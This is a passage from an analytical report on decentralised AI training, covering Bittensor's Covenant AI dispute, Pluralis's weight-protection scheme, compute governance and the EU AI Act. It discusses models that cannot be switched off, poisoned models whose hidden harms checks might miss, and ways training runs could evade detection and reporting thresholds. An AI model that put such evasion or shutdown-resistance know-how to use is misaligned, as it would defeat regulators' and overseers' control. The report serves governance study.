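Nobody tested the legal question in court, so the withdrawal does not prove that Runway was right. Version 1.5 was built on earlier versions whose licence let anyone distribute altered copies but did not require them to, so a company could still keep a new version private. The licence therefore does not rule out that Runway stole version 1.5, although one commenter argued that it did. Runway's right to publish depended on who owned the new weights, and any agreements between the companies on that were not public.

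Runway could publish version 1.5 because it had the files. Stability could have protected itself with a contract on who decides the release date, or by keeping the only copy on its own servers. Without either, whichever partner wants to release first sets the date. Commenters thought Stability had been holding the model back because of political pressure over the sexual images that the earlier version could produce. If they were right, Runway also overrode a safety decision by the company that had paid for the computing.

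Neither the company that paid for the model nor Runway, which published it, could withdraw it. Runway later deleted its page, but a user uploaded an archive copy, which ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes as a replacement for the deleted page.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after Covenant-72B came out, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare wrote that the network's promise to have no single controller "is a lie" and that its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, was really in charge. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day.

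| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets. | He has no power to do that. He sold some of the subnets' crypto tokens because the subnets were not running and were holding back nearly all of their miners' rewards. |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own chat channels. | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power. |
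| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. | He was "not even sure" what this meant. |
| He timed large, visible sales of crypto tokens to put pressure on Covenant. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and people notice whatever he sells. |

The first allegation and its denial differ less than they seem to, because under the rules in force in April 2026, a big investor could reduce a subnet's share of new TAO just by selling, with no special powers. Steeves says his sales had this effect, as anyone's would have. Dare experienced it as punishment, and because Steeves was such a large investor, the effect may have been much the same.

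#### What the three keyholders can do

Steeves did not answer the broader charge about who runs the network, and Bittensor's own documentation supports part of it. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, changes to the network's software and rules go through an administrator account called sudo. A group known as the Triumvirate controls this account with three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. According to an earlier version of Bittensor's developer documentation, the foundation appointed the three keyholders, and any two of them can act. That version uses the word "centralized" for this arrangement. Holders of TAO have no vote on the blockchain.

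Two keyholders could therefore rewrite the rules for emissions, so Steeves's statement that he can't suspend them is true only if he acts alone. Dare claims that Steeves effectively controls the other two keyholders, but the documents don't show whether he does.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, describes a replacement system that was not yet in force on the main network. Two of the three keyholders would first have to approve a proposal. Up to 32 other people, half of them chosen for their stake and half for owning successful subnets, would then have between 24 and 48 hours to object. The proposal would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it. If all 32 seats had different holders and the percentage counted all of them, blocking a proposal would take 17 people. The owners of the machines that do the training would get no seats of their own.

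#### The money and what survived

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement, and later to about $262, a total drop of 22%. Covenant had also been selling. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) traced two sales of subnet crypto tokens, for 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, that Dare made within hours of the announcement. Together they were worth roughly $10 million, or $10.2 million according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

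Other investors had reason to be angry, because Dare sold while his own statement was pushing the market down. TAO Daily also quotes another subnet owner, known as Fish, who says that Steeves built the first version of Covenant's training subnet and gave Dare the owner's key for free. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several more owners rejected Dare's account. But these owners also stood to lose if confidence in Bittensor collapsed, and TAO Daily serves the Bittensor community. Dare's profit is a good reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't change who holds the keys.

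The split divided what people had paid for. Covenant kept its engineers and their know-how. Steeves took over Subnet 3 and its stream of rewards, and rebuilt it as the Teutonic contest. The Teutonic-I report that dendriteholdings asks people to cite lists him as first author. The weights of Covenant-72B stayed public under the Apache licence, as Lidin and colleagues' download page shows. Holders of the subnet's crypto token, who had helped pay for the training, could download the model like everyone else but had no vote on Covenant's exit or on what replaced it.

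Steeves has since proposed letting investors replace the owner of a subnet that is more than a year old. They would build up "conviction" by locking up their crypto tokens, and could replace the owner once they had enough. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* puts the threshold at 10% and notes that takeovers can begin only after a further sudo transaction, so the Triumvirate would still have to enable them.

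### A model that no participant can copy

Publishing the weights also makes it impossible to charge for them. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long argues that volunteers alone cannot match the largest companies' computing, and that people will contribute on that scale only if they own part of the result. Long founded Pluralis to build a system that gives contributors this ownership. They would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied. Using the model would require a credential, and owners could transfer theirs to paying customers. Union Square Ventures, one of Pluralis's investors, describes the models as "protocol-owned", with the revenue going back to contributors. If a model earned $1 million a year after costs, someone who had supplied 1% of the computing would get $10,000 a year.

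None of this works if a contributor can copy the model and sell access more cheaply from a data centre. Splitting the model into stages, as Pluralis already does, is not enough to prevent this, because a patient contributor could repeatedly leave and rejoin under another name, receiving a different stage each time, until they had them all.

#### Changing the pieces so that old ones don't fit

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unextractable Protocol Models* to keep altering the stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 2, so together they multiply it by 12. The two machines pick a random number, say 3. The first multiplies its weight by 3 and the second divides its weight by 3, which gives 18 and ⅔, and the product is still 12. Later they do the same with 5, which gives 90 and 2/15. A thief who copied the first stage before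 this second change and the second stage after it has 18 and 2/15, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

Real stages use large grids of numbers, or matrices, instead of single weights. If *V* is the last matrix of one stage and *U* the first of the next, the machines choose a random matrix *T* that has an inverse and make this substitution:

**V × U = (V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U)**

They then discard *T*. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, each *T* is a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, too many to guess. The machines would repeat the change every 30 seconds. Newcomers would have to wait a minute before receiving a stage, because someone who saw two consecutive versions could work out how to match them.

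In tests, 10,000 such changes barely altered the output of Llama 3.2 1B or a smaller Alibaba model when the software used 32-bit numbers. At lower precision, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, unless the software kept a high-precision copy on disk. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%.

Long and colleagues also simulated a theft by assembling a Llama model from mismatched stages. At first, the model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch, so a thief would save some money but still pay for most of a training run.

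#### How many machines a thief would need

The thief's other option is to hold every stage at nearly the same time. Long and colleagues approximate the chance of this as:

**(T − 2) × (3 × p × R)ˢ**

Here *T* is the number of time steps (no longer the matrix), *p* is the thief's share of all the machines, *R* is the number of copies of each stage, and *S* is the number of stages. In a network with 32 stages and 100 copies of each (3,200 machines), a thief with 0.1% of the machines, or about three, has roughly a one in fifty billion chance of succeeding over a year of 30-second steps.

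With 1%, or 32 machines, the number in brackets rises from 0.3 to 3, and the formula no longer offers any assurance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that *R* has to stay small. But such a network grows by adding copies, and renting 32 consumer graphics cards is not expensive. The network could limit each person to a single stage, but then it would need a reliable way to tell when several accounts belong to one person.

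#### What Pluralis has shown so far

Long and colleagues tested the method only in simulations on single machines, and trained nothing larger than the biggest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Their training tests used the Muon optimiser, which suits these changes. Pluralis trained its main public model with AdamW instead, so the method would need more work before it could protect such a run.

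Machines from 330 contributors helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) states that no single party ever holds all the weights. But it also reports that Pluralis ran machines in every stage of the model, with 8 in the first, 16 in the last and 4 in each of the five between. Contributors could join only those middle five. Pluralis machines also saved regular copies of the stages to cloud storage. Pluralis could therefore assemble the full model, but contributors could not. The protective matrices were not among the run's settings, and the paper mentions them only as an extension.

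Pluralis also decided who took part. A central service, the Authorizer, checked each applicant's hardware and software, assigned the machine a stage and issued it a credential that soon expired. Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its credential. The run admitted about 60 contributors' machines at a time, and 208 of the 612 applicants got in. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized", although they call it permissionless.

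Pluralis supplied 44 machines of its own in addition to those 60, or about 42% of the total. If ownership had been divided by number of machines, Pluralis would have been by far the largest owner. Under Long's scheme, a company that organises a run and supplies much of the computing would receive much of the revenue and probably much of the control.

No larger run has tested the idea since. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, but its training run was a test of new software on only 62.4 billion tokens.

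### Who does the safety work?

The organisers control the model, if anyone does. dendriteholdings documents no safety alignment (training to keep a model from producing harmful text) for Teutonic-I, and advises deployers to add their own moderation, access controls and human oversight. Someone who wants harmful output won't add these safeguards, even if a careful company might.

Contestants also had no reason to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, because the contest's rules rewarded only better predictions of ordinary text. Such training uses computing power and can make those predictions slightly worse, so a contestant who did it would have been at a disadvantage. The organisers could have added a safety test to the rules.

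Covenant AI did somewhat more by fine-tuning a chat version of Covenant-72B to follow instructions. But a model can get better at following instructions without getting better at refusing harmful ones. People can also avoid whatever restraint the chat version has by downloading the base model separately.

Marin's open process lets outsiders object to a risky plan before the team carries it out, and they know whom to complain to because Open Athena employs the engineers. But an open process doesn't assign anyone to search the model for dangerous abilities. That work takes time and expertise, so a project would still have to pay someone or persuade a qualified volunteer to do it.

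Organisers also decide what counts as safe. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model trained on Psyche, the company's decentralised network. It promotes the model's top score on RefusalBench, which measures how readily a model answers requests that others refuse. Nous presents this as a sign that the model is "aligned to the user's values". Other developers would treat some of those answers as safety failures.

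### Is shared control safer?

Long thinks shared control has advantages over both secretive companies and open weights. If contributors could see the training recipe and data, a company could not quietly build in a political slant. If contributors all owned part of one large model, they would have less reason to race each other. If nobody could extract the weights, nobody could secretly remove the safeguards, because any change would need the agreement of many owners.

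The last of these is an advantage over open weights if the protection works. But it also depends on owners turning down profitable uses, even though their income would come from selling access. The argument about racing is weaker because the leading companies would keep competing even if a shared network existed. Covenant and Steeves fell out even though they had a financial interest in the same network.

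A public recipe would not remove the whole risk of poisoned models, which have harmful behaviour hidden in them, although Long writes that it would. A recipe only describes what participants were supposed to do. A dishonest participant could still submit harmful changes, and checks such as Gauntlet's might miss them. Looking for the damage afterwards would be harder if nobody could assemble the model. Long and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that unextractable weights prevent safety evaluations and could help people who want to run harmful services "without fear of takedown". They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model and publish measurements of its behaviour.

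USV argues more broadly for having many powerful AI systems, quoting the view that "the least safe number is 1". Several systems might keep each other in check, but having more of them also creates more chances for a reckless release.

The opposite worry is that nobody is accountable for a shared model. If someone found a dangerous fault in Covenant-72B, Covenant AI could publish a corrected version but couldn't replace the copies people already have, whereas a company that runs its own model can switch it off. Bittensor's keyholders control payments and software, not the copies of the model. Most of the machine owners are known only by account names on a blockchain, and none of them chose the training text. Each party could reasonably say that someone else is responsible, whatever the law might say about their duties.

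Long calls the inability to turn such a model off the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A model spread over many machines keeps running while enough of them stay online, and owners who earn money from it have a reason to keep their machines connected. Outsiders might sabotage the training by joining and submitting bad work, but this would help less as the network got better at detecting cheats. Beyond that, Long sees few options except physically cutting communications.

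How hard a shutdown would be depends on the number of copies. A split model stops if every copy of any one stage disappears and nobody has a backup. Suppose that a model has seven stages with 15 copies each, and that each owner independently has a 90% chance of obeying a request to switch off. The chance that at least one stage disappears completely is:

**1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁵)⁷ ≈ 80%**

With 100 copies of each stage, it falls to about one in 5,000. Pluralis-8B was far from that point, because Pluralis ran all of the first and last stages and could have stopped the model by turning off either one.

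## Which assumptions of compute governance does this weaken?

Governments can stop a dangerous training run only if they know about it and can reach the machines. Decentralised training makes both harder. As decentralised runs grow, governments will probably first lose the ability to find the computers, and lose control over who gets advanced chips last. A donor-funded run in an ordinary data centre, however, is about as easy to oversee as a company's.

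### The original argument

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control chips more easily than anything else that goes into an AI model. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy almost for free. Chips are physical objects, and they have four useful properties:

- They are detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building with its own cooling and power supply. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts.
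- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster, look up their speed and work out how large a model they could train.
- Their supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues also assume, though they mention it only in passing, that "only large companies" will attempt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP because it is out of reach for any consumer, university lab or start-up. They put the cost of such a run at $100 million or more, but the prices in their footnote give about $520 million, and $100 million is the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's. Either figure suggests a company that has a reputation to protect and that regulators can locate.

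They also recognised that the argument might weaken if better communication methods let a developer spread one run across many smaller sites, which would be harder to identify. They saw no basic obstacle to training models on many linked gaming GPUs, but in February 2024 they called doing so across a massively decentralised network "currently technically infeasible". In 2025, Pluralis's volunteers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on over 1,700 consumer GPUs, so such training is feasible at a small scale.

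### One donor, one data centre

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run leaves all four properties intact. The operator of its 768 chips could count them, record their use and switch them off. The Huang foundation buys computing time from CoreWeave, which presumably keeps the usual billing records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as a form of monitoring that governments could use today.

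Only the developer is different. Open Athena is a small non-profit with named founders, so a regulator would know whom to contact. But it has no customers to lose, and it could not pay a fine that would worry a large company. A regulator that watched only the biggest AI companies might also have missed the run if Marin had not announced it.

### Finding the computers

Low-communication training removes the need for one large building, and Kryś and colleagues warn that this makes AI training harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the smallest facility that inspectors could detect. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100.

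Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling plants. Smaller sites have cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's. The evidence comes from one test, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

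By peak speed, a B200 is worth about 2.27 H100s, which gives these sizes:

| Computing facility | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One Covenant-72B peer, with eight B200s | 18 |
| All of Covenant-72B's active peers, on average | 440 |
| Marin's 768 chips | 1,750 |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | 10,000 |
| One site training a 10²⁶-FLOP model in 100 days, at 40% of peak speed | 29,000 |

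Decentralisation did little to hide Covenant-72B's training run, which was so small that satellites would probably have missed it even if every machine had been in one warehouse. Decentralisation would matter much more for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A single site for such a run would need about three times the minimum number of chips that satellites can detect, but if the chips were spread among hundreds of owners, there might be no site large enough to detect.

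Cloud companies can also look for training on their own machines. Ansari reports that software trained on power and network data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it. The software does worse when several companies each host part of a run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to oversee models once they are in use, says each site's activity can even be indistinguishable from non-AI work. That seems too strong for Covenant-72B, because a company that rents out eight B200s for weeks can guess that the customer is doing AI work. It would have more trouble telling which model the work was for, or how many other machines were involved.

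A developer could also split a training run into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this, and Kryś and colleagues think that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

### Adding up the computing

For a run like Marin's, one organisation knows how many chips it used, for how long, and how much text the model processed. No participant in Covenant-72B had equally complete records, and even the run's reported total of training tokens is an estimate.

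It is also unclear which computing to count. The work that the software accepted came to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the rejected work would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, if the rejected peers did as much computing as the others. The higher figure is a better measure of the effort, but the lower one is a better guide to the model's abilities. In the Teutonic contest, entrants did not report their computing.

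Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to check them. Decentralised training makes this weakness worse. A regulator can demand records from a company that under-reports, but the organiser of a decentralised run may not know how much compute the run used.

A 44% uncertainty matters little for a training run far below a threshold, but the choice of what to count could determine whether the rules apply to a run close to it.

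### Switching off a run

Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as a reliable last resort if all the chips are in monitored facilities. That would have worked for Marin, but the software for decentralised runs is designed to keep training when machines drop out. Covenant-72B's peers came and went throughout the run, so a government that shut down half of them would have slowed the training but not necessarily ended it.

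Every large run so far has still had a few parts it could not easily do without. Covenant-72B's main validator supplied the official copy of the model, and the peers stored their pseudo-gradients with Cloudflare. Pluralis issued the credentials for its run and held all the first and last stages. A court order to any of these companies could have seriously disrupted the run that relied on it. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network in which peers coordinate directly and can replace any of these services, so that nobody who received such an order could carry it out.

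Publishing weights creates a separate problem, which also applies to Marin. No government can delete every copy, but Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a large model to many users still takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres that a government can reach. Networks that run models on many people's computers could put serving out of a government's reach too. *Beyond Training* observes that such a network at least has an identity that someone can monitor, whereas a model running privately on one person's computer has no network to monitor.

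### Keeping people away from the chips

Exclusion works better, because decentralised training still needs the chips, even though it changes where they are. Each Covenant-72B peer needed eight B200s, which are subject to US export controls. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to stay relevant, and suggest that governments pay more attention to memory and to the networking equipment inside each machine. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between peers, but each Covenant-72B peer still had to hold the whole model in over a terabyte of fast memory. Such memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

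The supply chain remains concentrated too. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government can follow a new chip from the factory to its owner whether that owner buys eight or 80,000, so Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips could keep working as dangerous models need less computing.

Exclusion has gaps, however. People can rent a chip in another country without possessing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that the US House of Representatives has again passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

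Tracking also came too late for millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. By comparison, Covenant-72B's active peers used about 200 chips.

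Chip controls also don't restrict access to openly released models. Someone who can't legally buy a B200 can still download Covenant-72B or Marin's models, just as they can download a model from Meta or Alibaba.

Exclusion would fail more completely if gaming cards could train large models. BlockTrain's developers, Toth and Oprisa, say they want to include consumer GPUs, but have so far trained only a small model. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of compute governance to protect privacy and ordinary business. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. If governments also had to track gaming cards, they would be monitoring a large part of the public.

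### Controls built into hardware

Ansari lists 20 ways to oversee AI through hardware, of which seven monitor its use, six verify developers' claims and seven enforce rules. He rates how close each is to being usable but does not rate them separately for donor-funded or decentralised runs. The last two columns below apply his descriptions to these cases.

| Method | Ansari's rating | One donor, one data centre | Many independent owners |
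|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Cover the whole run | Cover rented machines only |
| Export controls | Usable now | Work | Work for data-centre chips |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Identify the developer or donor | Identify those who rent, but perhaps not the organiser |
| A register of chips | Near-term | Leads to one site | Leads to many owners, one by one |
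| Meters inside chips | Needs research | Measure the whole run | Measure each chip, but someone must link the figures |
| Limits on links between chips | On-chip version speculative | Would hamper training across many machines | Would do little |

Low-communication training weakens limits on communication between chips more than it weakens other compute governance measures. One proposal would keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second for Covenant-72B's peers, which is one-sixteenth of the proposed limit. Even if they meant megabytes, as the reported transfer times suggest, the peers would have stayed within the proposed limit.

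Meters and off-switches inside chips are more promising for decentralised runs because they stay with the chip wherever it is used. But no working meter of this kind exists. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, they would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

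Ansari argues that governments must introduce these controls while a few companies still dominate chip-making and can be made to install them. He expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036, so the slower schedule would miss the earlier date. Both dates are rough judgements, and the earlier one assumes that distributed training matures while countries under export controls build their own advanced chip factories. The largest decentralised run has hardly grown since Covenant-72B, which makes it look less likely that distributed training will mature soon.

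### Mueller's objection

In *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024) rejects the idea of governing AI as a separate technology. He argues that what people call AI is a use of ordinary computing, which depends on devices, networks, data and software. Since no clear line separates AI from the rest of computing, a government that wants to control what AI can do must control all four. "Governing AI", he writes, therefore "means total control of distributed computing". In his view, no state has that much authority, and trying to acquire it would centralise power dangerously. He would regulate particular uses instead.

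Sastry and colleagues' proposals are much narrower than Mueller's description suggests. They propose monitoring only the largest concentrations of specialised chips, which would leave most people's computers unaffected. This answers Mueller as long as the most dangerous models need such chips. If volunteers could train equally dangerous models on gaming cards, AI hardware would no longer be distinct from other hardware, and Mueller's description would be mostly accurate.

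One advantage of regulating particular uses of crowd-funded models is that regulators can locate a hospital or bank that uses one, no matter who trained it. But Sastry and colleagues argue that such rules can't prevent the worst harms by themselves. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little hardware, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, and one person who used a model to design a pathogen could do enormous damage. They accept that compute governance doesn't solve this either when the dangerous model is small.

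### How much the small scale reassures

Decentralised training is a limited problem for now. Recent frontier models probably used at least 200 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B, and Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough for frontier training this decade. The organisers have also been easy to identify. Covenant AI published its methods, the blockchain recorded which accounts took part, and the main validator and storage company were known.

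This openness is voluntary, but projects that rely on strangers have good reasons for it. They must advertise to attract machine owners, and a network that pays in crypto tokens also needs publicity to attract people who will buy the tokens. A group that wanted to train a model in secret would have to do without these outside machine owners and token buyers. It would need members who already had plenty of chips and could trust each other. A government or a large criminal organisation is more likely to meet those conditions than a crowd. Such a group could still use the methods that Covenant-72B's developers published.

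The distance from the frontier is less reassuring if a model's danger depends on what it can do, whether or not better ones exist. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year. A network that stayed well behind the leading companies could eventually train a model as capable as their current ones. Epoch AI therefore warns that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres.

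Some specialised models already need very little computing. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a fifth of what Covenant-72B used. That much computing would cost about $190,000 at the B200 rental price used earlier. A dangerous biological model trained on the same amount would be a serious problem for compute governance, but one laboratory could afford to train it without help from a crowd.

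Proposals for international agreements differ on how much computing they treat as dangerous. The strictest that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It would have banned Marin's largest run and monitored INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. It would also monitor clusters above 16 H100s, a threshold that a single Covenant-72B peer just exceeds. Two other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵, so neither limit would apply to any of the three models.

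### Which assumption fails first

The assumption that only large companies build large models has already weakened, but Open Athena and Covenant AI were both easy to find. Of the four properties of chips, detectability is likely to fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion for hidden facilities in general. The other controls apply to chips that a government already knows about, while detection requires it to find the ones it doesn't. As sites get smaller, it also has to search more ordinary buildings.

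Counting would fail soon afterwards for any secret run, because nobody can add up the work of machines they haven't found. The ability to shut a run down could last longer if the organisers still depended on a main validator or one storage company. Exclusion should outlast all of these unless consumer hardware becomes good enough.

If governments tracked every new chip to its owner, they would only need to search for chips sold before tracking began. Better satellites would help less, since a decentralised run may not include a site large enough to see. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only data-centre chips, so it doesn't show that tracking would narrow the search for a network of gaming cards.

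## What rules apply to a model with no single developer?

The European Union's AI rules already cover models the size of Covenant-72B, and they would usually make the organiser of a shared training run responsible for the resulting model. California's and New York's laws apply only to models far larger than any that donors or crowds have funded, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Neither the EU nor the two states have clear rules for a network that nobody runs.

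### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other developers can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, reads them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They use two amounts of training compute:

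- **Above 10²³ FLOP,** the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. A model that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is exempt however much compute it took.
- **Above 10²⁵ FLOP,** the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk", meaning one that could affect the whole EU market. Whoever is responsible must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

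The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which affects either threshold or the definition of who is responsible. The higher threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

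The table also includes the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Run | Training FLOP | Above 10²³? | Increase needed to reach 10²⁵ | Increase needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No | 170-fold | 1,700-fold |
| Stable Diffusion | 8 × 10²² | No | 120-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Marin's Snowball | 1.2 × 10²³ | Just | 83-fold | 830-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | 21-fold | 210-fold |
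| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 3.7-fold | 37-fold |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Already above | Already above |

The Stable Diffusion figure uses the Commission's assumptions for a similar image model, which are A100 chips running at half their peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

A donor will probably fund a shared model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before a crowd does. That much compute would cost about $19 million at the B200 rental price used earlier, or about $34 million at the speed of Marin's largest run, and the Huang foundation could afford either amount.

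### Which computing counts

The European Commission counts only computing that directly changes the model's parameters toward the lower threshold. Covenant-72B's total is therefore 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which excludes work that the software rejected. Read literally, this rule would also exclude the computing used to generate practice answers in reinforcement learning, which made up about 80% of the total for INTELLECT-2.

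All computing that contributed to the model's abilities counts toward the higher threshold. If a developer privately generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, but computing for failed experiments does not. Rejected work in a network could fit either description. Covenant-72B's software accepted at most 20 submissions per round, so some of the rejected ones resemble the 90 discarded examples, while others failed the tests. The guidelines do not cover rejected submissions. Whether they count makes a difference of 44% for Covenant-72B, which is more than the 30% error that the Commission accepts in an estimate.

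The guidelines also include the rule of six, but it doesn't apply to mixture-of-experts models. Applying it to all 535 billion parameters of Marin's largest model would give 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly suggest that the model poses a systemic risk.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training has not finished. The act's rule is based on the assumption that developers can know this early because they allocate computing in advance. A permissionless network can't do this because its computing depends on who joins. Fewer peers joined Covenant-72B than planned, and far more could join another run. Under the guidelines, developers should keep checking their total during training, which partly addresses the problem.

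### Who is the provider?

The act puts its duties on the "provider". According to the definition quoted by the European Commission, a provider is a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not users pay. Uploading a model to a public site for the first time counts as placing it on the EU market, even if the provider is outside the EU.

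Covenant AI fits this definition best. It organised the run and chose the design and training text, and Lidin and colleagues released the model from an account called 1Covenant. The guidelines also give a similar example, in which a consortium or similar group has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model. The provider is then usually the coordinator, although it may be the group itself. Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance coordinates for its members, would fit that example more closely.

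The definition covers only those who both develop and release a model. Each peer arguably helped to develop this one by training it, but none of them released it. The validators are in the same position, even the main one, because influence over a run is not part of the definition.

The uploader is the provider only if it also developed the model or had somebody develop it. When a developer uploads a model to a site that somebody else runs, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. Hugging Face is therefore not the provider of Covenant-72B. Someone who later posts another copy is not the provider either, since the model is already on the market.

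#### Where the text gives no answer

The definition works less well if different people develop and release a model. Suppose that a network has no company behind it, and its software stores the finished weights where anyone can read them. An anonymous account that had no part in developing the model then copies the weights to a public site. The peers developed the model, but they did not release it. The network might count as an "other body", but it has no address where the Commission could contact it.

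The people who paid are not obvious candidates either. Buying crypto tokens helps finance a model, which might count as having one developed. But Subnet 3's token holders had no vote on what the network trained and released nothing under their own names.

It is also unclear when Covenant-72B was placed on the market. Peers had to download the current parameters throughout the run, and anyone with suitable hardware could become a peer. The guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market, but none describes a model that strangers download to train it.

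Finally, the rules apply only to models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", and the guidelines don't explain when a free release qualifies. Covenant AI probably meets this condition, because the owner of a subnet receives 18% of its emissions. Open Athena, a non-profit that gives its models to universities, is a harder case. In a footnote, the Commission says that models trained purely for research by academic groups and research non-profits aren't representative of what the act should cover. This supports exempting Open Athena, but the footnote explains why the Commission left some models below 10²³ FLOP out of its examples, and Marin's largest model took 27 times that much compute. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says it can be hard to know when the rules apply.

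### What an open-source provider still owes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to keep technical documents for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The last exemption makes a foreign network harder for the authorities to reach, because nobody in the EU has to answer for it.

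To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The provider also can't make money from access to the model. Covenant-72B's Apache licence meets the licence condition, and its download page describes the architecture and includes sample code. The Commission also expects an account of the model's limitations, which the page lacks. Crypto-token rewards probably don't count as making money from access, since nobody needs a token to download the model. However, none of the Commission's examples involves such rewards. A model that Pluralis's contributors owned and rented out would clearly not qualify.

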